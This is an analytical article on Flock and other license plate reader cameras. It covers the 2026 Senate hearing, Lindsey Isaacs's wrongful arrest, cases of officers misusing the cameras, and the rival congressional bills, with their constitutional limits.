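Network searches are most useful when criminals cross county lines. In Pennsylvania, a camera in a Berks County township flagged a license plate stolen in Bucks County. Police tied the vehicle carrying it to a bank robbery in Montgomery County. Police in Abington told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the cameras let them link crimes they would not otherwise have connected and helped them make arrests for shootings and armed robberies. Chief Frisz in Missouri credits plate readers with 30 to 50 felony arrests a year, including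 those of murder suspects caught within 24 hours. Police also used Flock to search for a gunman after a fatal shooting at Brown University.

In Austin, Texas, police scanned 75 million plates in a year and made 165 arrests, which led to 134 prosecutions, according to Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot*. That is about one arrest for every 450,000 scans, which supports Hawley's statement that the overwhelming majority of the people in these records did nothing wrong. The low arrest rate does not show that the readers are a poor police tool, since a scan takes no officer's time. Not all the arrests can be credited to Flock, because Austin had 40 fixed Flock cameras and, later, hundreds of Axon cameras on police vehicles, according to the City of Austin.

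These police figures are counts of cases in which a plate reader played some part. Officers might have caught some of the same people through witnesses, phone records or ordinary patrols. A real test would compare clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police solve, in similar places with and without the cameras. The cancellations of 2026 make this easier, because many cities switched off their cameras within a few months while others kept theirs. Researchers would have to exclude cities that only changed supplier, and allow for the possibility that the cities that gave up cameras had less crime to begin with.

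Hawley asked the companies for accuracy tests, contracts and lobbying expenses, but not for evidence that the cameras reduce crime or help solve it. Congress would need that evidence to judge what it would give up by restricting the cameras.

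## The 23 September hearing and the senators who joined

Hawley announced the hearing on Friday 18 September and held it the following Wednesday. He invited the chief executives of all four companies he was investigating: Langley of Flock, Rick Smith of Axon, Greg Brown of Motorola Solutions and Filip Kaliszan of Verkada. None came. Only Verkada responded to Roll Call for *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing* (2026). Its spokesperson said Kaliszan could not attend but the company was giving the subcommittee information. The spokesperson added that Verkada runs no nationwide network and that each customer can see only its own data.

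Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but Langley's absence is harder to excuse because he had known about the investigation for four weeks and his company had said it looked forward to working with the subcommittee. Verkada's answer, if accurate, addresses the complaint that made Cave Creek drop Flock, that outside agencies could search the town's records, but it doesn't address officers who look up a former partner on their own department's cameras.

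The hearing was one-sided as a result. All five witnesses were critics: a wrongly accused driver, a sheriff who had dropped Flock, advocates from two civil-liberties groups and a security researcher. At the pricing hearing in August, Hawley had at least one witness who defended the industry.

Hawley said his main worries were privacy and the presumption of innocence. He said the cameras had probably logged almost everyone in the country by now, without any grounds for suspicion, as if they were all criminals. According to Robles (2026), in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*, he also criticized the manufacturers for relying on police agencies to catch their own wrongdoers. The Milwaukee case supports that criticism.

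Durbin, the senior Democrat, argued that the number of cameras and the amount of information they gather set them apart from the plate readers that collect tolls. According to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), he also said that the Constitution never mentions privacy and that courts have inferred the right to it. He thought Congress could balance privacy and security and should take the lead. Durbin was right to worry about scale, but his comparison with toll readers leaves out earlier police use. Police were using plate readers to look for suspects long before Flock existed, as the ACLU's 2013 report described.

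### How troopers came to arrest Lindsey Isaacs

The best-known witness was Lindsey Isaacs, a 23-year-old from Palm Coast, Florida, who had spent 13 days in jail over a crash she had nothing to do with. Hawley had cited her case in his letters. The cameras played a smaller part in her arrest than the senators suggested.

Late on 4 October 2025, a speeding Dodge Durango changed lanes on Interstate 4 near Deltona and set off a chain-reaction crash that killed a motorcyclist, Joaquin Deno, and a couple in another car, Jorge and Nancy Salinas. The Durango's driver drove away.

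The witnesses disagreed about the Durango's color. A driver who stopped to help the victims told troopers that it was black. He later explained that it was dark and everything had happened quickly, according to FOX 35's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest*. A 911 caller said the Durango was maroon. The caller remembered "458" from its plate, AskFlagler reported. Isaacs drove a black Durango, and her plate began with four letters.

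A plate reader had photographed her car about three miles west of the crash, two minutes before it happened. A speaker in a recording transcribed by Cockatoo says troopers found the photo by searching a plate-reader database for Durangos after the first witness described a black one. More sightings led officers to her apartment complex within hours, according to a court filing published by FlaglerLive. Sheriff's deputies looked at the car there and reported damage on its left side that matched damage to one of the crashed cars, according to a Highway Patrol affidavit quoted by FlaglerLive. The patrol took the car away that night.

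It then kept the car for six months. On 17 April 2026 troopers arrested Isaacs on eight counts: three of vehicular homicide, three of leaving the scene of a fatal crash, one of leaving a seriously injured person and one of reckless driving (FlaglerLive, 2026). Figueroa reported that police arrested her at home, but FOX 35's *Florida Woman wrongly arrested for deadly hit-and-run shares experience* reports that the patrol told her to turn herself in. She told the senators that she spent three days in solitary confinement and ten more in another maximum-security unit.

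A different Highway Patrol team then examined her car and found no crash damage. Prosecutors dropped all the charges on 22 May, according to News 6's *No charges for driver after I-4 crash leaves 3 dead* (2026). Thirteen days after her arrest was only the end of April, so she was probably out of jail for about three weeks with homicide charges still pending. Within a day of clearing her, the authorities arrested another woman, who drove a maroon Durango with a plate that fit the caller's description. Prosecutors say this second woman had hired a mechanic to replace the doors and tires and remove the airbags.

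### What the camera recorded and what troopers inferred

As far as anyone has shown, the camera read Isaacs's plate correctly and accurately recorded when and where her car passed. Figueroa reported that the senators speculated about other people being falsely accused because of inaccurate information from the cameras. Roseville's false alerts make that a fair worry, but it is not what happened to Isaacs.

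Troopers took the sighting of a black Durango as confirmation of a witness's description. This was weak evidence, because the Durango is a common model and a search for one on a busy interstate will often find an unrelated one. They then seem to have stopped looking for anyone else. Isaacs's arrest report did not mention the 911 caller or another witness who had the second driver's full plate number. Investigators had also found maroon paint on a struck vehicle, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). In FOX 35's *New suspect charged after wrongful arrest in deadly Flagler County crash*, former FBI agent Jennifer Coffindaffer suggested confirmation bias. Troopers had reported "smudge or rub marks" on the car, but photographs released by Isaacs's lawyer show no damage.

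The timing could not have settled whether Isaacs was involved in the crash. She would have had to average 90 miles an hour to cover three miles in two minutes, and at 70 she would still have been more than half a mile short of the scene. The recorded account puts the camera only about two miles away, and she could have covered that distance in time by driving an ordinary 60 miles an hour. Her lawyer, Patrick McGeehan, used the camera record and her speed to argue that she was already well past the scene, which does not fit either set of figures. The published times and distances may be rounded. The paint, the plate and the undamaged car are much stronger evidence of her innocence.

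The same technology might have found the right driver. Police can search Flock with part of a plate, and the 911 caller had given troopers the first half, "458". If the maroon Durango passed a Flock camera that night, a search could have found it before a mechanic replaced its doors.

Isaacs is suing the Highway Patrol and the troopers who accused her in federal court, alleging that the troopers lied under oath about scratches on her car, according to FOX 13's *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*. She also alleges that the patrol never downloaded data from her car's event data recorder. The patrol has said it cannot comment on pending litigation. At the hearing, she called the technology itself "dangerous", according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026).

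Both views can be right, since a database that always produces a suspect makes it easier for careless investigators to stop early. But the other witnesses' proposed remedies would probably not have protected her. A judge would very likely have approved a search for Durangos near a crash that had just killed three people, and shorter data retention would not have mattered because police ran the search within hours. It might have helped to require police to find independent evidence before acting on a camera sighting, and to tell the judge about witnesses who contradict it.

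### The sheriff who could see faces

Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had been a Flock customer. Some of his constituents worried that the cameras' pictures could identify people, and he raised this with the company. He testified that Flock told him the resolution was too low to recognize anyone, although he could recognize the person in the pictures he was looking at. He said he could not get straight answers, accused the company of "dishonesty" and did not continue the contract. Flock did not respond to Figueroa's request for comment.

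Langley says his cameras do not recognize faces. That can be true of the software even if a sheriff recognizes a neighbor in a photograph, so he and Teeple may partly have been talking about different things. But Teeple says the company made a claim about the pictures themselves, and he had seen the pictures. Flock's images presumably vary with distance and light, so his experience does not show that people are recognizable in most of them.

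The sheriff's testimony probably influenced Republicans more than anything the advocates said, because police are the cameras' main users and usually their strongest defenders, and he said the company had misled him. The subcommittee did not hear from a sheriff who had kept the cameras, though far more sheriffs have kept them than dropped them.

### What the other witnesses asked for

Alasdair Whitney, legislative counsel at the Institute for Justice, wanted Congress to require a warrant for most searches of past movements, as his group's model law does. He called this "the bare minimum". He also suggested that Congress give federal police funding only to states and localities that adopt similar limits. His group's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), published in August, lists more than 100 incidents. That is about twice as many as The Washington Post found, but the database also includes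 wrongful stops and misuse by people outside law enforcement.

Whitney told the senators that none of his proposed restrictions would stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. This is mostly right for the stolen car, because a hot-list alert works in real time and does not depend on months of stored records. For the child, it depends on an exception for emergencies. But these were the two easiest cases he could have picked. A detective investigating a week-old robbery with only a vague description of the getaway car might not have enough evidence for a warrant, and the search could have provided that evidence. Police will raise this objection to any warrant rule, but no one was at the hearing to raise it.

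Chad Marlow, senior policy counsel at the ACLU, had already written a response to the changes Flock announced in August. He highlighted the company's admission that about 90 percent of searches already happen within a week of the camera recording the data. Flock's old 30-day default therefore kept records of everybody's movements for three extra weeks to serve about one search in ten. Some investigations do use those older records, but nobody has published how often those searches solve a case.

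Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer who has campaigned against the cameras on YouTube, testified that Flock does not store its data securely enough to protect it from theft, though he thought the company had recently begun to take the problem more seriously. He wanted every private company that sells surveillance to the government to undergo independent security tests. The stolen passwords that Wyden publicized in 2025 showed that the risk is real. Outside testing is probably the easiest of the witnesses' proposals for both parties to accept, because police could still run all the searches they run now.

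Jordan also asked for a national privacy law as strong as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That would be a much bigger change, and it might not cover the searches that senators were complaining about. The GDPR does not apply to police investigations of crime, which fall under a separate EU law. A similar American law could restrict businesses and homeowners' associations that use Flock cameras, but Congress would have to write different rules for police investigations.

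### Abortion patients and gun owners

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether police could use the cameras to track women in states with strict abortion laws. Marlow said it would be easy. Hawley agreed with Booker and asked how hard it would be to build a database of people who go to gun shows. He said that with this much data available, the temptation to use it would be incredible, "if not irresistible".

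Marlow replied that the two scenarios were more alike than the senators thought. He said he was glad they had raised both, because abortion patients and gun owners face the same threat from mass surveillance.

Both examples had precedents in the Texas abortion search and the earlier reports about federal agents and a gun show. Someone can make a list of visitors with only a camera near the entrance and a range of dates, without knowing any names in advance.

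Hawley had left abortion out of his letter to Flock. When a Democrat raised it at the hearing, he accepted it as an example of the danger and added one about guns that would alarm his own voters. The senators could share this concern without agreeing on either issue, because each needed only to imagine the other side controlling the searches.

But a warrant requirement would protect the two groups unequally. Going to a gun show is legal everywhere, so a judge should refuse a warrant for a list of the people who went. In a state that criminalizes some conduct around abortion, police could in principle show probable cause and get the warrant. Addressing Booker's concern would then require another rule about which offenses justify a search, or about sharing records with states that have different laws. Flock's new offense filtering is meant to let a town make that choice, but it relies on the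 searching officer to state the offense honestly.

### The Britt-Warnock letter

Earlier in the week of the hearing, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to the Justice Department about misuse of plate-reader data. They said safeguards were necessary "to protect against unauthorized access and abuse", according to Roll Call. They also wanted any funding for the technology to come with oversight, so that public money would not help people abuse it.

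It made sense to send this to the Justice Department, which gives grants to local police and can attach conditions to them without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The department also oversees the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose staff had run the questionable searches in Richmond and Palos Heights.

Grants have helped spread the cameras, and El Paso decided to shut down its cameras when Texas stopped paying for them. Conditions on federal grants could therefore change what many police departments do. They would not apply to a town that pays for its own cameras, or to a shopping center or homeowners' association.

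The senators' wording was mild. In the passages that Roll Call quotes, they wrote as if the government would keep funding the cameras, and they did not ask for a warrant requirement or a limit on how long police keep the records. Britt took the same position at the hearing, where she said she had seen cameras help save people in danger in Alabama and had also seen cases of abuse. She was the only senator in the press reports who mentioned any benefit from the cameras.

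The letter carried some local risk for Warnock because Flock is based in Atlanta. This may explain its careful language, although Britt signed the same text and had no such reason for caution.

### Which senators?

Nine senators had taken a public position by 2 October, with different degrees of commitment. A senator who voices concern at a hearing commits to very little. One who writes a letter puts a specific request on record, though the recipient can ignore it. A bill's sponsor has to defend its wording against police groups and the companies.

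Reports differ on whether Hawley had introduced his bill or only announced it. CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras* (2026) used "introduces" in its headline but "unveiling" below it. On 4 October, four days after his announcement, Hardin's *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act* (2026) still reported him as saying that he would introduce it.

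| Senator | Party, state | Date (2026) | What the senator said or did | What the senator wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | 26 August to 30 September | Wrote to four companies, chaired the hearing, announced a bill | Company records, then a federal law to limit abuse |
| Katie Britt | Republican, Alabama | Week of 21 September | Signed a letter to the Justice Department; spoke at the hearing of both rescues and abuse | Safeguards, and oversight of public funding |
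| Richard Durbin | Democrat, Illinois | 23 September | Voiced concern at the hearing about the scale of the network | A balance between privacy and security, set by Congress |
| Cory Booker | Democrat, New Jersey | 23 September | Asked at the hearing about tracking women who seek abortions | An answer on the risk; reports of the hearing give no specific remedy |
| Raphael Warnock | Democrat, Georgia | Week of 21 September | Signed the letter with Britt | Safeguards, and oversight of public funding |
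| Adam Schiff | Democrat, California | Week of 14 September | Signed a letter to Langley | An account of how Flock prevents misuse |
| Ron Wyden | Democrat, Oregon | Week of 14 September | Signed the letter with Schiff | The same account; in 2025 he had advised towns to remove the cameras |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Vermont | 2 October | Introduced a bill | Broader limits than Hawley's |
| Jeff Merkley | Democrat, Oregon | 2 October | Introduced the bill with Sanders | Broader limits than Hawley's |

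Schiff and Wyden wrote to Langley in the week before the hearing to ask what Flock was doing to "prevent system misuse of any kind". Wyden had been asking these questions for more than a year. Schiff sits on the Judiciary Committee and is the senior Democrat on its intellectual property panel, according to POPVOX, so he may have a say in any bill that comes before the committee.

Only two of the nine are Republicans; six are Democrats, and Sanders usually votes with the Democrats. Other senators may have spoken on 23 September without a reporter quoting them, but on this evidence the Senate's opposition was bipartisan mainly because Hawley was leading it. In the House, by contrast, members had introduced at least four plate-reader bills by 18 September, and Roll Call noted that every one was bipartisan or had a Republican sponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation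 and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), a briefing on the proposals before Congress, came out on 3 September, the day Hawley announced his letters to Flock's competitors.

Few Republican senators had joined, even though Republican voters viewed Flock's cameras about as unfavorably as Democratic voters did. In an August poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research group, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats had an unfavorable view of the cameras, as did 41 percent of all respondents. That is well short of a majority, so a Republican senator who values good relations with sheriffs could reasonably have decided to wait.

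### The cameras' defenders

No senator quoted by Roll Call or Figueroa defended the network as it stood. Neither source quoted Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, or Amy Klobuchar, its senior Democrat. That may mean little, since another subcommittee held the hearing, but a privacy bill could easily go through theirs.

FBI director Kash Patel gave senators the clearest defense of the cameras they heard that month when he testified before the full Judiciary Committee a week before Hawley's hearing. He said that local authorities put up the cameras and collect the information, in places where nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The FBI works with them "on a case-by-case basis and not a rolling-access basis", he told the committee. He said plate readers had helped after the shooting at Brown University and in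 the pursuit of people who prey on children, among other cases.

Patel described a legal question as settled when judges disagree on it. His account of the FBI's access is also hard to reconcile with what civil-liberties groups warned in May, that the bureau was preparing to buy nationwide access to plate readers. With a nationwide subscription, agents could still search one case at a time, but they would no longer have to ask the local police first.

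## The rival bills and what each would change

By 10 November 2026, members of Congress had filed or promised at least nine bills on plate readers, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). Most would restrict only federal agencies and federal money, so a town that pays for its own cameras could keep using them as it does now. The main exception, Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act, would also set rules for local police but would still let police decide whether to search. The Ban Flock Act, from Sanders, Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez, would use federal grants to push states and towns to give up the cameras.

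### Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act

Hawley's bill would require police to get written approval for each search (Cox, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*). Smalley reports that supervisors would also routinely audit searches for red flags, and Hardin adds that agencies would have to keep audit logs. None of the three reports mentions a warrant, so the approval would presumably come from inside the police department. That seems inconsistent with Hawley's comparison of the cameras to the writs of assistance, since Americans responded to those writs by requiring a warrant from a judge.

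Approving every search would be a lot of work. San Diego officers ran about 380 searches a day in 2024. A department that runs that many would have to search much less or let supervisors approve requests with little review.

Agencies would have to delete driver data after ten days, except in active investigations. This is looser than Flock's new seven-day default, but it would bind the many Flock customers that have kept 30-day retention, as well as Axon's and Motorola's customers. Police would lose little, because Flock says about 90 percent of searches happen within a week of the recording. The Tulsa deputy who pulled up a month of a driver's movements would have seen only ten days of them. But the limit will not mean much if an officer can preserve records just by declaring an investigation, and that deputy typed "investigation" as one of his reasons.

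Companies and local governments could not share the data with anyone outside government, or sell it to them. This would rule out sales to insurers or data brokers, which Hawley suspected but never showed were happening. Police departments could still share data with one another, so an officer in Texas could search cameras in Illinois. Cave Creek gave up its cameras over that kind of outside access. Police could also still search on behalf of immigration agents, or for someone like the Texas woman who had an abortion, as long as someone approved the search.

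The security rules would require encryption and storage in the United States, and would ban hardware and software from "foreign adversaries", a label that federal regulations apply to China and Russia, among others. Encryption protects data from a thief who copies the files, but not from one who logs in with a stolen police password, the weakness Wyden found in 2025. Smalley reports that the bill would also block outside vendors from seeing driver data. That might cover the gig workers in the Philippines who worried Hawley in August. The storage rule alone would not, because workers abroad could still view images stored in the United States.

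The ban on facial recognition would not affect Flock today if Langley is right that its cameras do not use it, but it would keep the company from adding the technology later. It would probably not prevent FreeForm searches for a man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat, because those rely on clothing.

More surprisingly, Hawley's bill seems to lack a penalty for violations. His 2025 bills on personal data and AI products allowed lawsuits, but press accounts of this one mention no right to sue and no fine. Without a penalty, a police department that kept its records for a year would face little consequence.

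### The Ban Flock Act

Sanders told Meyer (2026) in *Bipartisan backlash against a technology that has been abused by law enforcement* that the cameras were like making every American wear an ankle monitor. His bill, which the three sponsors announced on 2 October, would bar federal agencies from using plate readers. Ludwig (2026), in *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*, reports that the ban covers the data as well as the cameras, so an FBI agent could not get around it by searching a town's records.

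In Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), the sponsors say the bill would block federal funding for states and towns that use the technology. Ludwig and Meyer describe a stricter condition, under which a government could get the money only if it had a law or policy prohibiting plate readers. Read literally, this would require even a village with no cameras to adopt such a law or policy before it could receive a housing grant. The condition would apply to aid from several federal departments, including those that handle policing, border security, roads, housing and health.

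The bill is narrower than the outright ban its name suggests. Ludwig notes that local governments and private owners could keep using the cameras, so a city would only have to forgo the grants, and a shopping center would lose nothing. Toll cameras are exempt. The sponsors also left room for Congress to pass a later law letting police use plate readers for a specific purpose, with deletion after 48 hours. Congress could do that anyway, so the clause mainly shows what the sponsors would accept. The ACLU also wants a 48-hour limit.

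People could sue the federal government if its use of plate readers violated their rights. Meyer adds that state attorneys general could also sue. As Cox describes it, the provision would not help someone whose local police had misused the cameras.

Hajar Hammado of Demand Progress called the bill the "gold standard" for federal legislation on Flock. Sanders argued that it would work better than Hawley's because the cameras are too powerful to regulate effectively. He said that once they are in wide use, it will be "very hard to bring it back". The cancellations of 2026 are evidence against that prediction, since more than 280 local governments had already ended or declined to renew plate-reader contracts without any federal law.

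### The House bills

On 15 July, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before searching data from state and local surveillance systems, including plate readers (*Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act*, 2026). Agents could keep the data for 30 days, or longer if it was evidence in a prosecution or a court extended the time. The bill would also bar the use of federal money to buy or install the systems, with narrow exceptions. Self said his bill codified Supreme Court rulings. That claim goes too far, because the Court has required warrants for phone location records but has never ruled on plate readers.

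In 2025, local officers ran many of the immigration searches for ICE as favors. A warrant rule for federal agencies would have to cover these searches too, or agents could avoid it by continuing to ask local officers to run them.

Greg Steube, the Florida Republican who had told police to "GET A WARRANT", filed the FLAFO Act on 24 September. Focal News describes a rule much like Self's. Federal agencies would need a warrant to access networked plate readers, with exceptions for some defense and security agencies, emergencies such as terrorism, and missing-person cases.

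Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett's Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act would bar federal agencies from using automated systems that "identify, track, or record individuals", according to The Washington Times (2026). States, towns and tribes could not spend federal money on such systems. Published descriptions of the bill include no warrant option. The bill names Flock's cameras, but its wording could plausibly cover much ordinary video security too.

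Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, announced his Flock-Off Act in July and introduced it in early September. Representative Burlison's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026) lists what federal money could no longer pay for, including cameras, subscriptions, cloud storage and data-sharing deals. Federal agencies would have 180 days to remove federally funded systems, and states and towns would have the same time to stop operating theirs if they wanted to stay in the relevant grant program. If a city spent $100,000 of a police grant on plate readers after the ban, the granting agency would withhold further money under that program until the city repaid the $100,000 to the Treasury.

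Police1, a news site for police officers, points out that agencies could still use cameras they had paid for locally under the bill. A city could therefore buy the cameras with its own money and spend its federal grant on patrol cars. Massie made the bill sound broader when he said it would withhold federal money from places that use Flock to watch law-abiding people. Fitzgerald (2026) also described it too broadly in *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?*, writing that a city with such a contract would lose all its federal funds.

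Nobody knows how much difference a funding ban would make, because no one has published a total for federal spending on plate readers. Jones (2026) reports in *Congress is playing catch-up with Flock cameras* that Warnock and Britt asked the Justice Department to disclose its share by 21 October. Jones also notes that a $300 million department program announced in the summer lists plate readers among the equipment police can buy. Abbott's spokesman said federal money had paid for most of the Texas cameras. If that is typical, Massie's funding ban would have a large effect.

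The Flock-Off Act has exceptions for tolls and for cameras within a mile of the northern and southern borders that are meant to catch unlawful entry, human trafficking or drug smuggling. Burlison's summary lists no exception for speed and red-light cameras. Fitzgerald reports that street-safety advocates fear for those cameras because the bill covers automatic ones meant for the "recording of a motor vehicle". In San Francisco, excessive speeding has fallen by 84 percent where the city installed speed cameras. Ro Khanna of California, the bill's only Democratic cosponsor at its introduction, told Fitzgerald that he supports speed and red-light cameras and that police do not abuse them the way they abuse Flock. Adding an exception for these cameras to the bill would resolve the advocates' concern.

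The table sets out five of the bills. "None reported" means that the sponsors' summaries and press accounts mention no such rule.

| Bill and main sponsor | Warrant | Retention | Federal funding | Right to sue | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | None reported; written approval for each search | 10 days | None reported | None reported | Longer retention for active investigations |
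| Ban Flock Act (Sanders) | Federal use largely banned | 48 hours, if a later law allows police use | Aid only for governments that prohibit plate readers | Yes, against the federal government | Tolls |
| PRIVACY Act (Self) | Required for federal searches of state and local data | 30 days for data obtained with a warrant | No money to buy or install systems | None reported | Evidence in a prosecution; court extensions; narrow funding exceptions |
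| Flock-Off Act (Massie) | None reported | None reported | No money for cameras, subscriptions or data sharing | None reported | Tolls; border cameras |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (Burchett) | Federal use banned | None reported | No money for such systems | None reported | None reported |

Of the five bills, only Hawley's would limit how long a local police department that takes no federal money can keep its license-plate records, and none would require such a department to get a warrant. The Institute for Justice's model law, which Whitney recommended to Hawley's subcommittee, would require a warrant for most searches of past movements.

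### An officer with a false reason

Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, looked up a former partner's plate and typed "investigation" as the reason. Under Hawley's bill, an officer would have to ask in writing before running such a search. Anyone who searched as often as Ayala, who looked up one plate 124 times, would have to make up many reasons, and that would probably deter most officers.

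It would not stop all of them. A busy supervisor might approve a request that cites a real but unrelated case, and some officers have no supervisor. Jones reports that Warnock and Britt told the Justice Department about a police chief who allegedly searched for the vehicles of a former partner and her daughter about 600 times in 13 months. Regular audits might catch this if someone other than the chief ran them. The ten-day limit would hardly matter in such a case, because someone who searches every day does not need old records.

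The Ban Flock Act would stop the officer only if his city gave up its cameras to keep its grants. Massie's and Burchett's bills would apply only where federal money had paid for the system, and Self's warrant rule would not cover city police.

Requiring local police to get a warrant would have been the best protection. An officer would have to swear to a judge that he had probable cause, and lying under oath is much riskier than typing one word into a box. But the software would have to enforce the rule. If Flock ran searches without asking for a warrant number, an officer could ignore the law and hope nobody checked.

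### A description that fits the wrong car

Hawley cited Lindsey Isaacs's arrest in his letters, but his bill would not have protected her. A supervisor would surely have approved the troopers' search for Durangos. They ran it within hours of the crash, so a ten-day limit would not have stopped it either.

If the Ban Flock Act had persuaded Florida's governments to give up their plate readers, troopers could not have used them to find her car. They also could not have used them to look for the maroon Durango that prosecutors now say was involved. The bill's right to sue would add nothing, since her complaint is against state troopers and she is already suing them.

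A rule requiring independent evidence could have stopped the arrest, but neither Hawley's bill nor the Ban Flock Act contains one, as reporters have described them. As a smaller first step, Congress or a state could require police to record how many vehicles fit a description and give that number to the judge who signs the arrest warrant. If six black Durangos had passed cameras near the crash at about the right time, the match alone would have meant at most a one-in-six chance that any given driver was the one police were looking for. The chance would have been lower still if the witness was wrong about the color, as the 911 caller's account suggested.

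### What closing the records would hide

Hawley's bill would shield driver data from public-records requests. This protection is useful because if plate-reader records are public, a stalker without a police login can still ask the city where a car has been.

But open-records laws also exposed much of the misuse that led to the bill. Wyden's staff examined logs released under those laws, and a Milwaukee man found Ayala's searches for his plate in logs released the same way. Hawley himself had stressed that a private citizen caught Ayala, the officer in that case.

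The definition of "driver data" matters because it could cover audit logs, which show what an officer did, as well as sightings, which show where a driver went. The public has a much stronger claim to the logs. But a log entry often contains the plate the officer searched for, so a loosely written exemption from disclosure could cover both. Flock has already begun redacting its network logs, and a federal law might give police departments a reason to withhold the rest.

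A better version would keep sightings private, release the logs with the plates removed, and let vehicle owners ask who had searched for their own plate. Police would need to delay the answer during a real investigation to avoid alerting the suspect. Even with a six-month delay, the Milwaukee man could have learned about the searches.

### Is a ban the only answer?

Chad Marlow of the ACLU told Smalley it was a very good sign that leaders of both parties were sponsoring bills. He wanted Congress to unite behind one of them, and said only a ban could fully protect people. Even the Ban Flock Act falls short of that standard, because a city could keep its cameras if it gave up the grants.

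Marlow is right that rules about searching do not stop the collection of data. Under Hawley's bill the cameras would still record every passing car, and a future Congress could extend the ten-day limit to a year with a single amendment. Rules also need people to enforce them. Flock has about 140,000 monthly users, according to the Warnock-Britt letter. The known cases involve 50 or so officers, about one in 2,800 users, but nobody knows how many of the other users' searches have been checked. On 23 September, the day of Hawley's hearing, police arrested five Indianapolis officers accused of running dozens and sometimes hundreds of searches on people they knew.

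A ban would have drawbacks too. Britt told Jones that the cameras had helped Alabama police investigate murders and burglaries, and had recently helped them find a person with dementia. A town might reasonably decide, as Tempe did, that these benefits don't justify keeping a record of everyone's movements. But preventing the stalking cases does not require a ban, because nearly all of them would be stopped if the software enforced a warrant rule. The stronger argument for a ban is that police should not have the records at all, however well they behave.

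Police can fairly object that a warrant takes time and that a vague lead may never amount to probable cause. Requiring written approval instead would answer most of that objection, which may be why Hawley chose it, and emergency exceptions would answer some of the rest. Not all police support the cameras, and Smalley reports that some officers and prosecutors have recently questioned whether Flock searches are constitutional.

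### How far Congress can go

In *Resistance to Flock's Eye of Sauron Grows in Congress*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, Kirkwood (2026) says a federal ban on the cameras would be unconstitutional and that this is why Massie would withhold funds instead. The constitutional claim is too broad, because Congress has wide power over interstate commerce, and Flock is a Georgia company that sells its service in 49 states and moves data among them. Congress has less power to tell state and local police how to do their jobs.

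Hawley's limits on selling and keeping plate data look similar to the restrictions in a 1994 law that the Supreme Court has upheld. That law restricts how state motor-vehicle departments sell and share drivers' personal information. South Carolina challenged it, and the Court unanimously upheld it in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) because it regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them govern their own citizens in a particular way.

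His approval and audit rules are more constitutionally doubtful. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. A state could argue that making a police sergeant review and sign every search is similar, although the sergeant would be supervising the department's own work. Congress could reduce the legal risk by instead requiring companies such as Flock to make their software refuse any search without an attached approval.

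Sanders and Massie avoid that problem by using grants, which have limits of their own. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold a small part of states' highway money to raise the drinking age, but said that such conditions should relate to the purpose of the money. Plate readers are clearly related to police grants, but much less so to housing grants. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funds to make it expand the program. The Department of Health and Human Services pays for Medicaid, so the Ban Flock Act would be hard to defend in court if its condition covered Medicaid funds. Meyer mentions only grants, which suggests that the sponsors intended a narrower condition. Massie's bill is the safest of the three legally, but it would also put the least pressure on a city that can do without federal money.

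### Flock asks for a federal law

Flock sent no one to the hearing, but its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, answered Hawley in a September letter. He wrote that privacy should not depend on "one vendor's good judgment, its current leadership, or its commercial incentives", and that this was why Flock had consistently supported clear and sensible legislation. Hawley took the letter as agreement that Congress needs to create a federal framework.

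Langley told The Washington Post in August that he had expected states and towns to require the safeguards Flock offered as options, and that they had not. He has a point about the legislators. But Flock could have made those safeguards mandatory at any time, and it did not announce that it would do so until August, after the Post had investigated officers' misuse of the cameras.

Flock has good commercial reasons to want a federal law. It would bind Axon and Motorola too, and might reassure cities that are thinking of leaving. Much of Hawley's bill would change little for Flock, since its default retention period is already shorter than the bill's and it says it does not use facial recognition. The bill would also still let police share records with one another, and the size of that shared network is a large part of what Flock sells. Flock supports legislation, but it opposed the Perry-García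 amendment, which would have ended most police plate reading.

Congress could also write a federal law that overrides stricter state ones, such as the Illinois ban on using plate data for immigration enforcement. Haley does not ask for this in the passages Meyer quotes, but it is worth watching for in any bill the industry supports. Flock spent $430,000 on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and hired two more firms in August. Axon, Motorola and Verkada also have lobbyists in Washington.

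### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

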